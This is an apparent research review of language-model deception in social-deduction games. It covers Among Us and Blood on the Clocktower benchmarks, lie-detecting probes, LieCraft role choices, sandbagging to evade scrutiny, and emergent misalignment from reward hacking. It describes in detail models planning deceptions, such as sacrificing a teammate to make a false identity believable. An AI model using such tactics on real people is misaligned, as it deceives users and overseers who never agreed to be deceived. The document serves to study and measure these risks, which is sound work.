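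Ahn and colleagues conclude that physical deception matters more for winning than talk does. Their evidence points that way, but it comes from a comparison of only six models. In an earlier experiment with 192 games, in which GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3.6-27B each played against copies of themselves, pretending to do tasks was not positively associated with winning. The acts most closely associated with winning were killing out of sight of witnesses and fleeing afterwards. Both require a kill, and impostors win by killing crewmates, so some of the association has nothing to do with deception. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they label deception may simply be competent play.

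Models that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71 across the 12 models. A model that wins often as an impostor may therefore be good at the game in general rather than at deceiving in particular.

### A conspiracy in Blood on the Clocktower

The most recent results come from Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf in which every player has a special power. The members of a small evil team know each other, and their leader, the Demon, kills someone each night. The good players don't know who is on which side. They vote each day on whom to execute, and win if they execute the Demon.

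Dwarkesh Patel, a technology podcast host, spent about $20,000 having models play this game. In each of his 386 games, one model controlled the whole good team and another controlled the whole evil team. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes a game in which GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5.

Harper, the Demon, claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, an evil character whose power does not depend on staying alive. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him. "I'm expendable," Alex wrote, "especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper." The Undertaker is a good character who learns the true role of an executed player.

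Harper made the accusation, and the good players executed Alex. The real Undertaker then used his power and announced that Alex had indeed been the Baron, and that Harper's information must therefore have been genuine. Harper became the most trusted player and kept killing good players at night until the evil team won.

Alex's message makes this unusually good evidence of planning, because in it Alex predicts what another player will find out and what the others will then believe about Harper, before either happens. The accusation was true. Harper only needed to lie about being the Investigator, and the good team's own investigation made that lie credible.

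In another game Patel describes, a player deceived the others almost entirely with a true statement. Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6, and the good players had correctly identified the Demon. One of the Demon's teammates had the power to take over his role if he died. She joined the others in demanding his execution and told them, truthfully, that he was the Demon. She added that if the game continued after his death, a good player who claimed to be the Saint must have been lying. In her private reasoning, she noted that the others would have no way of knowing she had become the new Demon.

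Patel picked these examples because they impressed him, and he doesn't say how often such plans occurred or failed. Ahn and colleagues found only one planned sacrifice of a teammate in their 192 games with older or smaller models. But losing an impostor in Among Us is usually a bigger setback than losing Alex was, so the difference may come from the rules as well as the models.

Patel rates the models with an Elo system, and Astra, released in September 2026, comes out about 430 points above Opus 4.6, released that February. In the standard formula, a lead of that size corresponds to winning 92% of games:

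1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)) ≈ 0.92

The benchmark is self-published and has not been peer reviewed. More importantly, the 430 points reflect skill at the game as a whole, so they don't show how much of Astra's lead comes from deception. A model can gain rating by lying well on the evil team, catching liars on the good team, coordinating with teammates or following complicated rules. Patel credits the improvement to coherence over long games, coordination and strategic reasoning.

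Clocktower Radio, another self-published leaderboard for the same game, lists win rates for each side. Every match consists of two games, and the models swap teams for the second.

| Model | Rating | Wins as good | Wins as evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1747 ± 105 | 76% | 74% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1743 ± 101 | 88% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1636 ± 77 | 68% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1227 ± 92 | 13% | 37% |

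Kimi and MiMo have almost the same rating, but Kimi seems better at playing evil and MiMo at playing good. Kimi played 34 matches and MiMo 26, so part of this difference may be luck. More unusually, DeepSeek V3.2 won more often as evil than as good, although the good team won 60% of games overall. Across all 25 models on the leaderboard, win rates as good and as evil have a correlation of about 0.76, close to what Ahn and colleagues found in Minecraft. A single rating is therefore a fair guide to how well most models play evil, but it can be badly wrong for a particular model.

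Some Werewolf benchmarks also report results by role. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* shows GPT-5 clearly in the lead, with an overall rating of 1,492 according to The Decoder. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's Among Us sandbox has a separate "Deception Elo". Kaggle's Game Arena, a public platform where language models compete, also includes Werewolf.

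The evil team's win rate depends on skills besides lying, such as choosing victims and counting votes, and on how good the opponents are. An evil team that wins 90% of its games against gullible villagers may lie no better than one that wins half its games against perceptive ones.

### Why the findings conflict

Much of the conflict disappears once it is clear what each study counts as success.

| Measure | Used by | What it can miss or distort |
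|---|---|---|
| Any false claim in a scripted scene | DeLeeuw and colleagues | Whether the model can keep up the lie |
| The speaker's own label | Agarwal and colleagues | Lies the model doesn't admit; it also counts honest caution as deceit |
| A judge's label | Milkowski and Weninger, Ahn and colleagues | Whether anyone was fooled |
| Votes by other players | O'Gara | Whether the liar was good or the voters were poor |
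| An outside detector's guess | Kao and colleagues | What the hidden player said, and whether people would have believed it |
| Winning | Patel | Which skill won the game |

A player who lies in every sentence and gets caught at the first meeting scores high if researchers count falsehoods but low if they count wins. The Demon's teammate who truthfully accused him would add little to a count of falsehoods, though her deception was the most elaborate in the game. Milkowski and Weninger's impostors, by contrast, could win while hardly lying, because the crew often failed to agree on whom to eject.

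How much a model has to lie also depends on the game. In Among Us, an impostor can win by killing unseen and saying little, whereas in Blood on the Clocktower the evil team has to explain away the evidence that good players collect with their powers. More complicated rules give strong models more opportunities to deceive, but they also make it easier for weak models to make mistakes.

Results also depend on the prompt and the harness, so a good or poor result may not be due to the model alone. With GPT-4.1 mini on both sides, Ahn and colleagues changed only how the crewmates remembered events and planned ahead, and the impostors' win rate fell from 60% to 25%. Bauer's models got no benefit from step-by-step reasoning, but Clocktower Radio reports that play improved considerably when its harness required models to consider several explanations of events before acting. The two used different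 games and models, and a general instruction to reason differs from a requirement to compare explanations.

The age of the models probably explains much of the rest. Bauer, Milkowski and Weninger, and Kao and colleagues all published in 2026, but GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 came out in 2024. Bauer's conclusion that current systems are still ineffective at complex manipulation over many turns may have been true of the models he tested, but it doesn't fit the Astra game, in which one player planned a deception that depended on the other side discovering something later.

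These studies don't share a scale, so nobody can say how much models' lying improved between 2023 and 2026. There is better evidence that models improved at the games as a whole. Stronger models already escaped the vote more often in Hoodwinked, and Patel's ratings rose steeply within 2026. The lies themselves also seem to have changed. O'Gara's killers typically denied the murder and blamed someone else, as Lena did, while Astra's team gave up one of its own members to make a false identity believable. But these examples are not directly comparable, because O'Gara was illustrating what killers often did and Patel was showing the best of 386 games.

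## The argument that game deception shows a real ability to deceive

In one of Patel's Blood on the Clocktower games, GPT-6 Astra sacrificed one of its own players to make another's false identity believable. It is tempting to conclude that a model that can plan such a deception in a game could also plan one outside it. Park and colleagues draw conclusions of this kind from many of the systems described so far. They hold that a range of AI systems have learned to deceive, and that regulators should by default treat any system capable of deception as high-risk or ban it. They don't set out their reasoning in steps, but it comes to something like this:

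1. The system reliably gets its opponents to act on false beliefs.
2. It learned or worked out how to do this, and nobody scripted it.
3. The skill is not tied to that game.
4. So the system could deceive elsewhere.

The conclusion is about capability, so a usually honest model doesn't contradict it. The later survey with the same title, *AI Deception* (2025), makes the stronger claim that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it. The four steps don't support that claim.

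### Winning and misleading

In one of the most detailed studies of game deception, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of *Among Us* for safety research. Each game has five crewmates and two impostors. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting both impostors. The impostors win by killing enough of the crew, or if 50 time steps run out first. An impostor can therefore win without deceiving anyone, which makes the study's results harder to interpret.

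Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models, which they assigned to the seven seats at random. They gave each model one Elo rating as an impostor ("Deception Elo") and another as a crewmate ("Detection Elo"), both starting at 1500. Suppose an impostor rated 1600 faces crewmates with an average rating of 1500. Its expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((1500 − 1600)/400)) ≈ 0.64

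If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 11.5 points. If it loses, it drops about 20.5.

This calculation does not include what the impostor said, so Deception Elo measures overall skill at playing the impostor, much as Patel's ratings reflect skill at the whole game.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had much higher Deception Elo than the other models. Smaller and older models detected deception about as well as the reasoning models did. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models have improved more at deceiving than at detecting deception.

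Part of this gap may come from team size. An impostor has one partner and a crewmate has four, so a strong crewmate affects the result less than a strong impostor does. Detection ratings would then be close together even if the models differed widely at spotting lies. In the Minecraft version of the game and on Clocktower Radio's leaderboard, models that did well on one side tended to do well on the other.

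Sarkar, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to measuring deception itself. They trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on a simplified Among Us with one impostor. After every message, the program asked each surviving crewmate whom it would vote for, and recorded the probability it gave to the real impostor. The sum of these probabilities, B, determined the speaker's reward:

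reward for a crewmate = B after the message − B before it

For impostors, the researchers reversed the sign. Suppose three crewmates assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the real impostor, which add up to 1. The impostor blames someone else, and the probabilities fall to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The sum is now 0.6, so the impostor earns 0.4.

An impostor trained this way optimizes for false beliefs in others, which is almost exactly what the functional definition of deception requires. The trained impostors imitated the crew's way of talking and answered accusations with counter-accusations, and crewmates who hadn't seen the murder sometimes believed them. However, Sarkar and colleagues mainly evaluated the crew, which won 51–56% of games against impostors that had trained against it, so it is unclear how much the impostors' messages typically changed the crew's beliefs.

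### Borrowed tricks

Pluribus learned to bluff without any human games to copy, but a language model was probably trained on strategy guides for the game it is playing. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave their models only the rules, without the sample moves and personalities that earlier researchers had supplied, and they describe the resulting deception as emerging naturally. But they think the models had probably encountered Among Us in training and learned that deception helps. They also told impostors in the instructions that they could perform fake tasks, and included "Fake Task" in the list of actions, so the models did not invent that trick.

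A model that learned to deceive from examples can still have the ability, just as someone who learned to bluff from a book can still bluff. The origin of the skill matters mainly as evidence of how far it extends, because a model that can only repeat standard alibis may fail in an unfamiliar situation.

When DeLeeuw and colleagues disguised the game by renaming the two sides Snails and Slugs, all six models they tested still lied, so the lies did not depend on familiar labels. A game with newly invented rules would be a harder test. Astra's plan to sacrifice a teammate also went beyond a stock phrase. The general idea may well have come from human players, but the model had to fit it to the characters in that game and predict what the Undertaker would learn.

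### Beyond the game

The argument depends most on the claim that the skill can be used outside the game. This claim is false for single-game programs, since Pluribus can only bet and AlphaStar can only command its units.

Park and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the research behind AlphaStar and CICERO can later contribute to deceptive products. They suggest that successors to CICERO might one day advise politicians and business leaders. This may be a good reason to oversee the research, but it concerns systems that someone else might build and does not show that AlphaStar can deceive outside StarCraft.

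A language model playing a werewolf, by contrast, lies in ordinary English, and it uses the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) as when it answers a customer's question. Its ability to lie is therefore not confined to a separate game-playing program.

A model with the same weights may perform well in one situation and badly in another. A game makes lying unusually easy to plan because the rules specify what the model has to hide and from whom. In other tasks, a model would have to notice for itself that lying would help, and guess what the other person already knows.

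Some models have deceived outside games, at least in simulations. *The Point of No Return* (2026) presents examples of deception from four fairly small reasoning models in five settings. One is a bluffing game. In the others, the model guides someone through a maze, gives investment advice, sells a car or negotiates over outside offers. The researchers made deception useful but never told the models to deceive. These are collected examples, so they don't show how often the models deceived. They are still better evidence that language models can deceive outside games than Werewolf wins, however many, because they don't require assuming that the skill carries over from games.

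### A lie detector trained outside the game

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso looked for a connection inside Microsoft's Phi-4 using probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations.

To train each probe, they ran Phi-4 on two contrasting kinds of example and recorded its activations halfway through the network, for the last ten words or word fragments of each example. The probe learned to tell the two kinds apart from these activations. One set of examples consisted of correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Another used the same questions and answers but added an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. A third came from earlier research on reading and controlling models' internal states.

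The researchers then tested the probes on games of Among Us, comparing the results with GPT-4o-mini's scores of every action for lying and for deception. The probe trained on examples from earlier research reached an AUC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. An AUC of 0.99 means that the probe gives a random deceptive action a higher score than a random honest one 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, the probe trained on plain factual answers also performed well.

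If these probes detect lying, Phi-4's lies in the game have something in common with its falsehoods elsewhere, and the argument depends on this. But the probes might score highly just by recognizing which players are impostors, because the impostor's prompt includes its role and the deception label nearly coincides with that role.

How well would such a probe do? Suppose that crewmates never lie, that impostors lie in half of their actions, and that impostors take two of every seven actions. Of the honest actions, five in six then come from crewmates. A probe that recognized impostors and nothing else would rank a lie above these every time, and would tie with the rest:

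5/6 + 1/2 × 1/6 ≈ 0.92

That is close to the 0.94 for lying. If GPT-4o-mini also counted everything impostors do as deceptive, the same probe would score a perfect 1 for deception. The shares in this example are invented, but Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that crewmates almost never lied and that impostors sometimes told the truth. They acknowledge that their probes might be reacting to the role names, and noticed that the probes also respond to harmless uses of words like "suspicion".

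A better test would compare true and false statements by impostors only, in a version of the game that gives the roles neutral names.

The probes trained on dishonesty also could not tell correct from incorrect answers when nobody had told the model to pretend. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this is because a model reading a wrong answer is not trying to be dishonest. To check, they had Phi-4 continue from the beginnings of wrong answers. After "If you cross your eyes for too long, they will get", it continued "tired and sore" instead of claiming that they get stuck. It did not always recover, and in another example its answer still wrongly had Henry VIII holding a turkey leg. If their explanation is right, the probes respond to something closer to acting dishonestly than to falsehood.

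Even then, the model might only be acting, since it was told to pretend to be dishonest in one case and to play an impostor in the other. A shared signal for playing a dishonest part would still support the argument about ability, because anyone could assign the model such a part in another task. But it would not show that the model plays the part without being asked.

A signal that accompanies lying also does not necessarily cause it. In Llama 3.3 70B, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found an internal feature related to promoting honesty that separated impostors from crewmates with an AUC of 0.967. When they used such features to steer impostors toward honesty, small adjustments had no effect and large ones produced nonsense, such as "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY".

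*Four Bridges* (2026) reports on a game in which one AI player has information that the others lack. It takes an honesty adjustment that other researchers developed in scenarios where models report on themselves, and applies it to Qwen3.6-27B. The stronger the adjustment, the less the model deceived. Honesty training developed in similar scenarios also carried over to the game. Unless the model simply became worse at playing, this is stronger evidence than a probe's score, because changing something that matters for honesty outside the game changed behavior inside it.

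### Does training on games make models less honest?

If honesty training carries over into games, training on games might also affect a model's honesty elsewhere. Researchers could test this directly by training a model to play an impostor and comparing its honesty before and after on tasks unrelated to games. Sarkar and colleagues did not run this test, but their results show why it would be useful.

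In Sarkar and colleagues' experiments, both crewmates and impostors learned to lie. Crewmates were rewarded when others came to suspect the real impostor, whether or not their messages were true, so they often made up evidence and said whatever was most convincing. In one discussion, Green says that Red has killed Blue. Red is the impostor, but Blue is alive and speaks next, agreeing that Red is guilty. The researchers aren't sure whether these statements come from the training or from a small model's poor memory, so the statements may not all be lies. The researchers still consider the behavior potentially dangerous outside the game.

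Later projects also train models on such games. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes an arena that can reward models for inferring hidden information and for influencing a group's decisions. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) tests trained models on games they did not practise. Some habits carried over to these new games, where models on the majority side voted for hidden opponents more often. For models on the hidden side, training changed how they deceived more than how much they deceived.

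Past a certain point, more practice raised the models' win rate in the practised games from 81.1% to 85.6% but lowered it in the new games from 54.4% to 44.7%. Some of this decline has little to do with deception, because the models also made more moves in an invalid format in the new games (8.7% of actions, up from 5.9%). Still, part of what they learned was evidently specific to the games they had practised.

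Experiments with other kinds of training suggest that training could make a model better at lying without making it lie more often. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studied conversations in which models had a reason to lie. One kind of training, graded for deception, made the models' lies succeed more often without clearly changing how often they lied. An audit that only counted lies would have missed this change. The experiment covered few models, so the evidence is limited.

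*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained narrowly on narcissistic, psychopathic and Machiavellian traits lied in about 48% of cases on a separate deception task, up from 34% before the training. Narrow training can therefore make a model lie more in other settings. However, this training targeted antisocial traits, and a model trained to play Werewolf may learn to lie only in that game.

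### Anecdotes and missing controls

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which researchers took as evidence of real linguistic ability. But nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

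Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in AI research. One example is a test in which GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and claimed to have a vision impairment. Park and colleagues cite the same test as evidence of deception outside games, and stress that the evaluators gave some hints but never suggested lying. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. They add that the full prompts are not public, so it is hard to know what encouraged the lie.

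Some game studies have the same weaknesses that they criticize in other research. Patel picked his most impressive examples from 386 games. Park and colleagues picked a few of CICERO's messages, and they don't identify any specific AlphaStar game. Game studies also often lack controls. A model playing a werewolf may say something false by mistake, so researchers need to know how often the same model says false things when it has no role to hide.

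Games make it easy to compare how a model behaves with and without a reason to lie, because the same model can play both sides. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that crewmates almost never lied, which makes it unlikely that the impostors' lies were random errors. But the comparison doesn't always support the claim that models have a real ability to deceive. In the Werewolf games of Agarwal and colleagues, villagers labelled their own statements deceptive almost as often as werewolves did.

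The other reply is that one good example is enough to prove an ability. Summerfield and colleagues answer with a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. She may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, and only a repeated pattern can show which. This is right about a single false statement, but a longer plan is harder to produce by accident. Alex explained to Harper in a private message why the sacrifice would work, and it then worked. This one example does not show how often such deception happens.

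There is less disagreement about whether models can deceive than the tone of the critique suggests. Summerfield and colleagues accept that models are able to deceive and that they do it on instruction. They mostly doubt whether models are inclined to deceive. They add that a model that can deceive but follows instructions is less of a risk, because people can tell it what to do. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who want to commit fraud can also give it instructions.

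### What success and failure can show

A model that repeatedly fools its opponents can fool opponents of that kind under those conditions. Models can fail for many reasons besides inability. Ahn and colleagues' Minecraft impostors made no kills until the researchers gave the players a written map. If the researchers had stopped before that, they might have concluded that the models couldn't play an impostor at all.

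Training can also bring out abilities that prompting does not. Sarkar and colleagues' small model won less than 20% of its games as a crewmate before training. A model might also play badly on purpose. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso raise the possibility that future models will hide their skill at deception to avoid scrutiny, and suggest further training to bring it out.

Game results are therefore most useful against claims that a model is unable to deceive. If a developer says that its model cannot keep a false story consistent under questioning, Werewolf games in which the model keeps one consistent refute the claim, even if the rules allowed lying or the model was prompted to lie. The developer could not prove the claim by showing that the model plays Werewolf badly.

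Most of these models played against other models, some of which were easily fooled. Their victories therefore don't refute the claim that a model cannot deceive an attentive person, which would have to be tested in games against people.

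## The argument that permitted deception says nothing about conduct outside games

Few people think worse of a friend for bluffing at cards, and a defender of game-playing AI can ask why anyone should think worse of a language model for lying in Werewolf. The defender can grant that the model is able to deceive people elsewhere. What is in dispute is whether its lies in the game show any inclination to do so. The argument that they don't has four premises:

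1. All the players accept that they may receive false signals.
2. Developers trained the system to win, or a prompt told it to.
3. An honest system that did as it was told would therefore deceive too.
4. Conduct that honest and dishonest systems share cannot tell them apart.

Lies in a game are therefore no evidence of how the system behaves where nobody has agreed to deception. An "honest" system here is one that does not deceive people who haven't agreed to be deceived.

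### The magic circle

The idea that games suspend ordinary rules of conduct is much older than game-playing AI. The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga developed it in *Homo Ludens* (1938), a book about play in human culture. A passage reprinted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Johan Huizinga on finding order in the playground* lists the card table, the stage, the tennis court and the "magic circle" among the places where "special rules hold good". Writers on game design now use "magic circle" for the boundary around any game. Caillois, in *Man, Play and Games*, describes the rules of play as conventions that temporarily replace ordinary laws.

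A game doesn't permit everything, though. Huizinga describes the rules of play as "freely accepted but absolutely binding", in a definition quoted in *Homo Ludens: A Renewed Reading* (2022). A poker player may bluff, but she may not hide an ace in her sleeve. Similarly, the argument from permission covers a program that bluffs but not one that reads its opponents' cards through a flaw in the software.

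Aupers, in *Spiritual Play*, reads Huizinga as drawing a rigid line between games and real life. But in the chapter *Play and Contest as Civilizing Functions*, Huizinga calls the border "hazy". He writes that gamblers at the roulette table readily admit they are playing, while speculators on the stock exchange insist they are doing serious business, yet their mentality differs very little. Life insurance began in late medieval Genoa and Antwerp partly as betting on whether people would live or die.

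Albert Carr argued in a 1968 Harvard Business Review essay, "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", that business is a game with its own ethics. Lee, in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, quotes his remark that bluffing in poker "does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer", which is the conclusion of the argument from permission, applied to people. Carr thought the same was true of most bluffing in business.

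Kirkpatrick (2002), in *A Critique of "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, replies that business is not a game. A card player makes money by outsmarting the others, but a business makes money by supplying what its customers want, and customers who fall for a seller's bluff tend not to come back. Kirkpatrick also objects to Carr's view that the law sets the rules of business and that any legal move is therefore fair. *Of Dice and Men* objects that Carr treats games and poker as interchangeable, although only some games allow bluffing, so business might not allow it even if business were a game.

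These objections show how much depends on the first premise, which requires the people who receive the false signals to have accepted them. One player's belief that everybody is playing is not enough. A customer who asks a chatbot whether her ticket is refundable has not agreed to receive false answers, whatever the company thinks about the ethics of business. Carson's hardened negotiators are different, because each knows what the other is doing. Even within a game, players may accept some false signals and not others. CICERO's opponents knew that other players might lie about their plans, but nobody had told them that one of those players was a program.

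### Playing a part

For language models, the argument has another source. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, so that people can say the character "knows" or "thinks" something without attributing to the model human characteristics it lacks. Apparent deception is one of the two main cases to which they apply the idea. On this view, a model assigned the part of a werewolf in Werewolf is playing that character when it claims to be an innocent villager.

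This fits the warning in Shkolnikov's paper against confusing a character's objective with the model's. But it is only a limited defense of the model, because the helpful assistant is a character too. A model that lies to a customer is playing a part just as much as one that lies to a villager in a game, and the customer is no better off for it. If role-play excused the lie in the game, it would excuse every other lie the model tells.

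So the role-play view can't separate games from the rest of life. It does suggest more useful questions about a model's propensity to deceive: which roles will the model play, who can assign them, and does it drop a role when the game is over? A model that lies only when someone openly casts it as a werewolf is less worrying than one that takes on a deceptive role by itself.

### What a lie in a game is worth as evidence

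The fourth premise is a claim about probability, and a made-up example shows how strong it is. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dishonest. Suppose also that honest models lie in 95% of their games as a werewolf, because the game calls for it, and dishonest ones in 98%. The observer then sees the model lie. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is dishonest becomes

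(0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.103

The suspicion has risen from 10% to 10.3%. "Says nothing" is a slight exaggeration, but the lie tells the observer next to nothing.

Other conduct can tell her much more. The table uses the same starting suspicion of 10%, and all its figures are illustrative.

| What the model does | Honest models that do this | Dishonest models that do this | Suspicion afterwards |
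|---|---|---|---|
| Lies as a werewolf | 95% | 98% | 10.3% |
| Refuses to lie as a werewolf | 5% | 2% | 4.3% |
| Lies about the game afterwards, when the experimenter asks for a truthful account | 2% | 20% | 52.6% |

The game doesn't require the lie in the last row, since the model has already won or lost, and the experimenter never agreed to be lied to. Honest models would rarely tell such a lie, so it raises the probability that the model is dishonest above one half, even though most dishonest models wouldn't tell it either.

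The second row is a reminder that the evidence is lopsided. Meeting everyone's expectations reveals little, but defying them can reveal a good deal. A model that refuses to lie even as a werewolf lowers the suspicion by more than half. (This assumes that it isn't refusing in order to look honest.)

After a model lies in one game, watching it lie in more games adds very little evidence, because copies of the same model with the same instructions tend to do the same thing. Even if each game were independent evidence, ten lies in ten games would raise the suspicion to only about 13%.

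Researchers who want to learn about models' propensity to deceive therefore need to look for lies that the game didn't call for, or study models outside games. *LH-Deception* takes the second approach, simulating a long series of tasks in which one model does the work and a supervising model checks its progress and gives feedback. A supervisor in a real workplace has not agreed to receive false reports, so the first premise would not justify them there.

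### LieCraft, where players choose whether to deceive

In most social-deduction games, the harness assigns the roles, so a werewolf's lies follow from its instructions. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) designed *LieCraft*, a game in which players choose their own roles. They argue that models recognize familiar games and behave in ways that don't carry over to real use, so they invented new rules and set the game in places like hospitals and banks.

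Five models play three missions. A mission goes like this:

1. Each player secretly chooses to be a cooperator, who helps the mission, or a defector, who sabotages it. Defectors learn what everyone else chose.
2. The players pass round a shared hand of cards, and each plays one. Some cards help the mission and others harm it.
3. The harness shuffles the played cards and reveals them, so everyone sees what the group played but not who played what.
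4. The players discuss who might be a defector, then vote on whether to continue. There are up to five such rounds.
5. At the end, the cooperators can accuse one player by majority vote.

A cooperator sometimes has nothing better to play than a harmful card, so playing one doesn't prove guilt, and a defector who does it can blame bad luck. The researchers calculated that five cooperators playing perfectly would still play three harmful cards in about 9% of missions.

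They tested 12 models, the newest from early 2025, in more than 1,000 games across ten settings with the same underlying rules. In the hospital setting, for example, the defectors secretly favor some patients over others, and in the insurance setting they deny as many claims as possible for profit. The table shows how often six of the models chose to cooperate.

| Model | All ten settings | Fantasy | Finance | Hospital |
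|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 76% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 71% | 90% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 | 78% | 12% | 83% | 79% |
| Gemma3-12B | 73% | 92% | 31% | 82% |
| Gemma3-27B | 53% | 85% | 15% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 13% | 13% | 29% |

The models differ far more here than they would if a prompt had made them all defect. The fourth premise applies only to conduct that honest and dishonest systems share, but a choice that one model makes 5% of the time and another makes 80% of the time could, in principle, distinguish honest systems from dishonest ones.

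The setting also matters, partly as the magic circle would suggest. Fantasy is the most game-like of the ten settings, a quest with cards for strength and wisdom. On average, the 12 models cooperated 60% of the time there, compared with 75% in eight of the other settings. The comparison leaves out the criminal setting because the roles are reversed there, with cooperators acting as efficient criminals and the alternative being to go along with undercover police. Qwen2.5 was the extreme case. It nearly always betrayed its companions on the quest but usually cooperated in the hospital, so its behavior in the fantasy game was a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

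But the two Gemma models cooperated more on the quest than elsewhere. Gemma3-12B defected in 69% of its choices in the finance setting, which is about exploiting an unstable market for profit. It may have been confused, because the researchers found that models of up to about 20 billion parameters struggled with the game, and some output "I AM A DEFECTOR!" The setting hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated in less than a third of its choices everywhere.

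It would be easy to conclude that Claude is honest and Gemini is not, but the defector's role was still an allowed role, and it carried points. In the example scores that Olson and colleagues give, a defector gets 2 points for taking the role and another 5 for a successful sabotage, provided that nobody catches her. The cooperators gain 5 points for accusing a defector and lose 5 for accusing one of their own. The researchers' model assumes that both roles earn the same from cards, and that the cooperators accuse a lone defector 30% of the time and an innocent player equally often. The defector can then expect

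2 + 0.70 × 5 = 5.5 points

while the cooperators' accusations bring them nothing on average. Olson and colleagues kept only those scoring schemes in which the defector came out between 3 and 10 points ahead. So an honest model whose instructions were to score as many points as possible would have had a good reason to defect, and the third premise still has some force.

There is some evidence that the models responded to the points. When the researchers multiplied every reward by ten, which leaves the comparison between the roles unchanged, most of the open models barely changed their choices. Some of them did when only the reward for catching a defector grew. Gemini had the second-lowest skill rating of the 12, so defecting so often did not help it much. Claude had the highest, so its cooperation probably didn't come from misunderstanding the scoring.

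A further experiment, by Olson and colleagues, bears more directly on whether conduct in the game is related to conduct outside it. They took versions of the open models that had been altered internally to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests, and had them play against the originals. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models chose to defect much more often, while the Qwen and Llama models changed less. If a model's readiness to refuse harmful requests also influences which role it picks in a card game, then its choice of role carries some information about its character. But the altered models also became worse at winning, so the change may have damaged them more generally and made their choices more erratic.

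Claude was also the most successful defector, winning nearly half of the games in which it took that role. This is a good example of high capability with low propensity. However, the evidence for the capability is narrow. If Claude made about the same number of choices in each setting, more than nine-tenths of its defections came from the quest and the criminal setting. It never chose to deceive in the hospital setting, so how well it would do so there is unknown.

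The paper's results hardly support the claim in its summary that all models were willing to "outright lie". GPT-4o sorted the successful deceptive remarks into types, and outright falsehoods made up 9% of them for one DeepSeek model, 1% for Gemini and none for the other ten. Most models mainly tried to steer the others' opinions or, when accused, shifted the blame. The paper's citations also need checking against the originals. For example, the source listed for a claim about Diplomacy is "LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations", a title unrelated to the game. This doesn't affect the researchers' own measurements.

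LieCraft does not compare how models play with how they behave outside games. If the models that often chose to defect also lied more to users in ordinary tasks, the choice of role would be a useful warning sign. Without that comparison, the rates measure only how models play when a game lets them choose sides.

### Does permission matter in training?

The argument so far has treated a game as evidence about a finished system, but training on a game might also change the system. Permission could matter here too, because a model that learns to lie under rules that call for lying may learn something different from one that learns to lie where it shouldn't.

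Experiments on a technique called inoculation prompting suggest that it does. They address a problem called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can lead to bad behavior elsewhere. Models that learn to write insecure code, for example, may also express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. The same can happen after training on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) follows up Anthropic's 2025 work on this effect in its production training with experiments outside a production setting.

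Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried a remedy that kept the bad examples in the training data but added an instruction before each one asking for the bad behavior. After training, they tested the model without the instruction.

In their simplest experiment, which didn't involve misbehavior, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions written in Spanish and in all capital letters. Normally, the model would pick up both habits. But when every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English, often still in capitals. The instruction had accounted for the Spanish, so the model didn't adopt it as a habit.

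Putting the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of training examples of insecure code and of reward hacking greatly reduced emergent misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behavior and showed it even when the instruction was absent, but it spread less. A sentence saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similar sentence that didn't mention errors did not.

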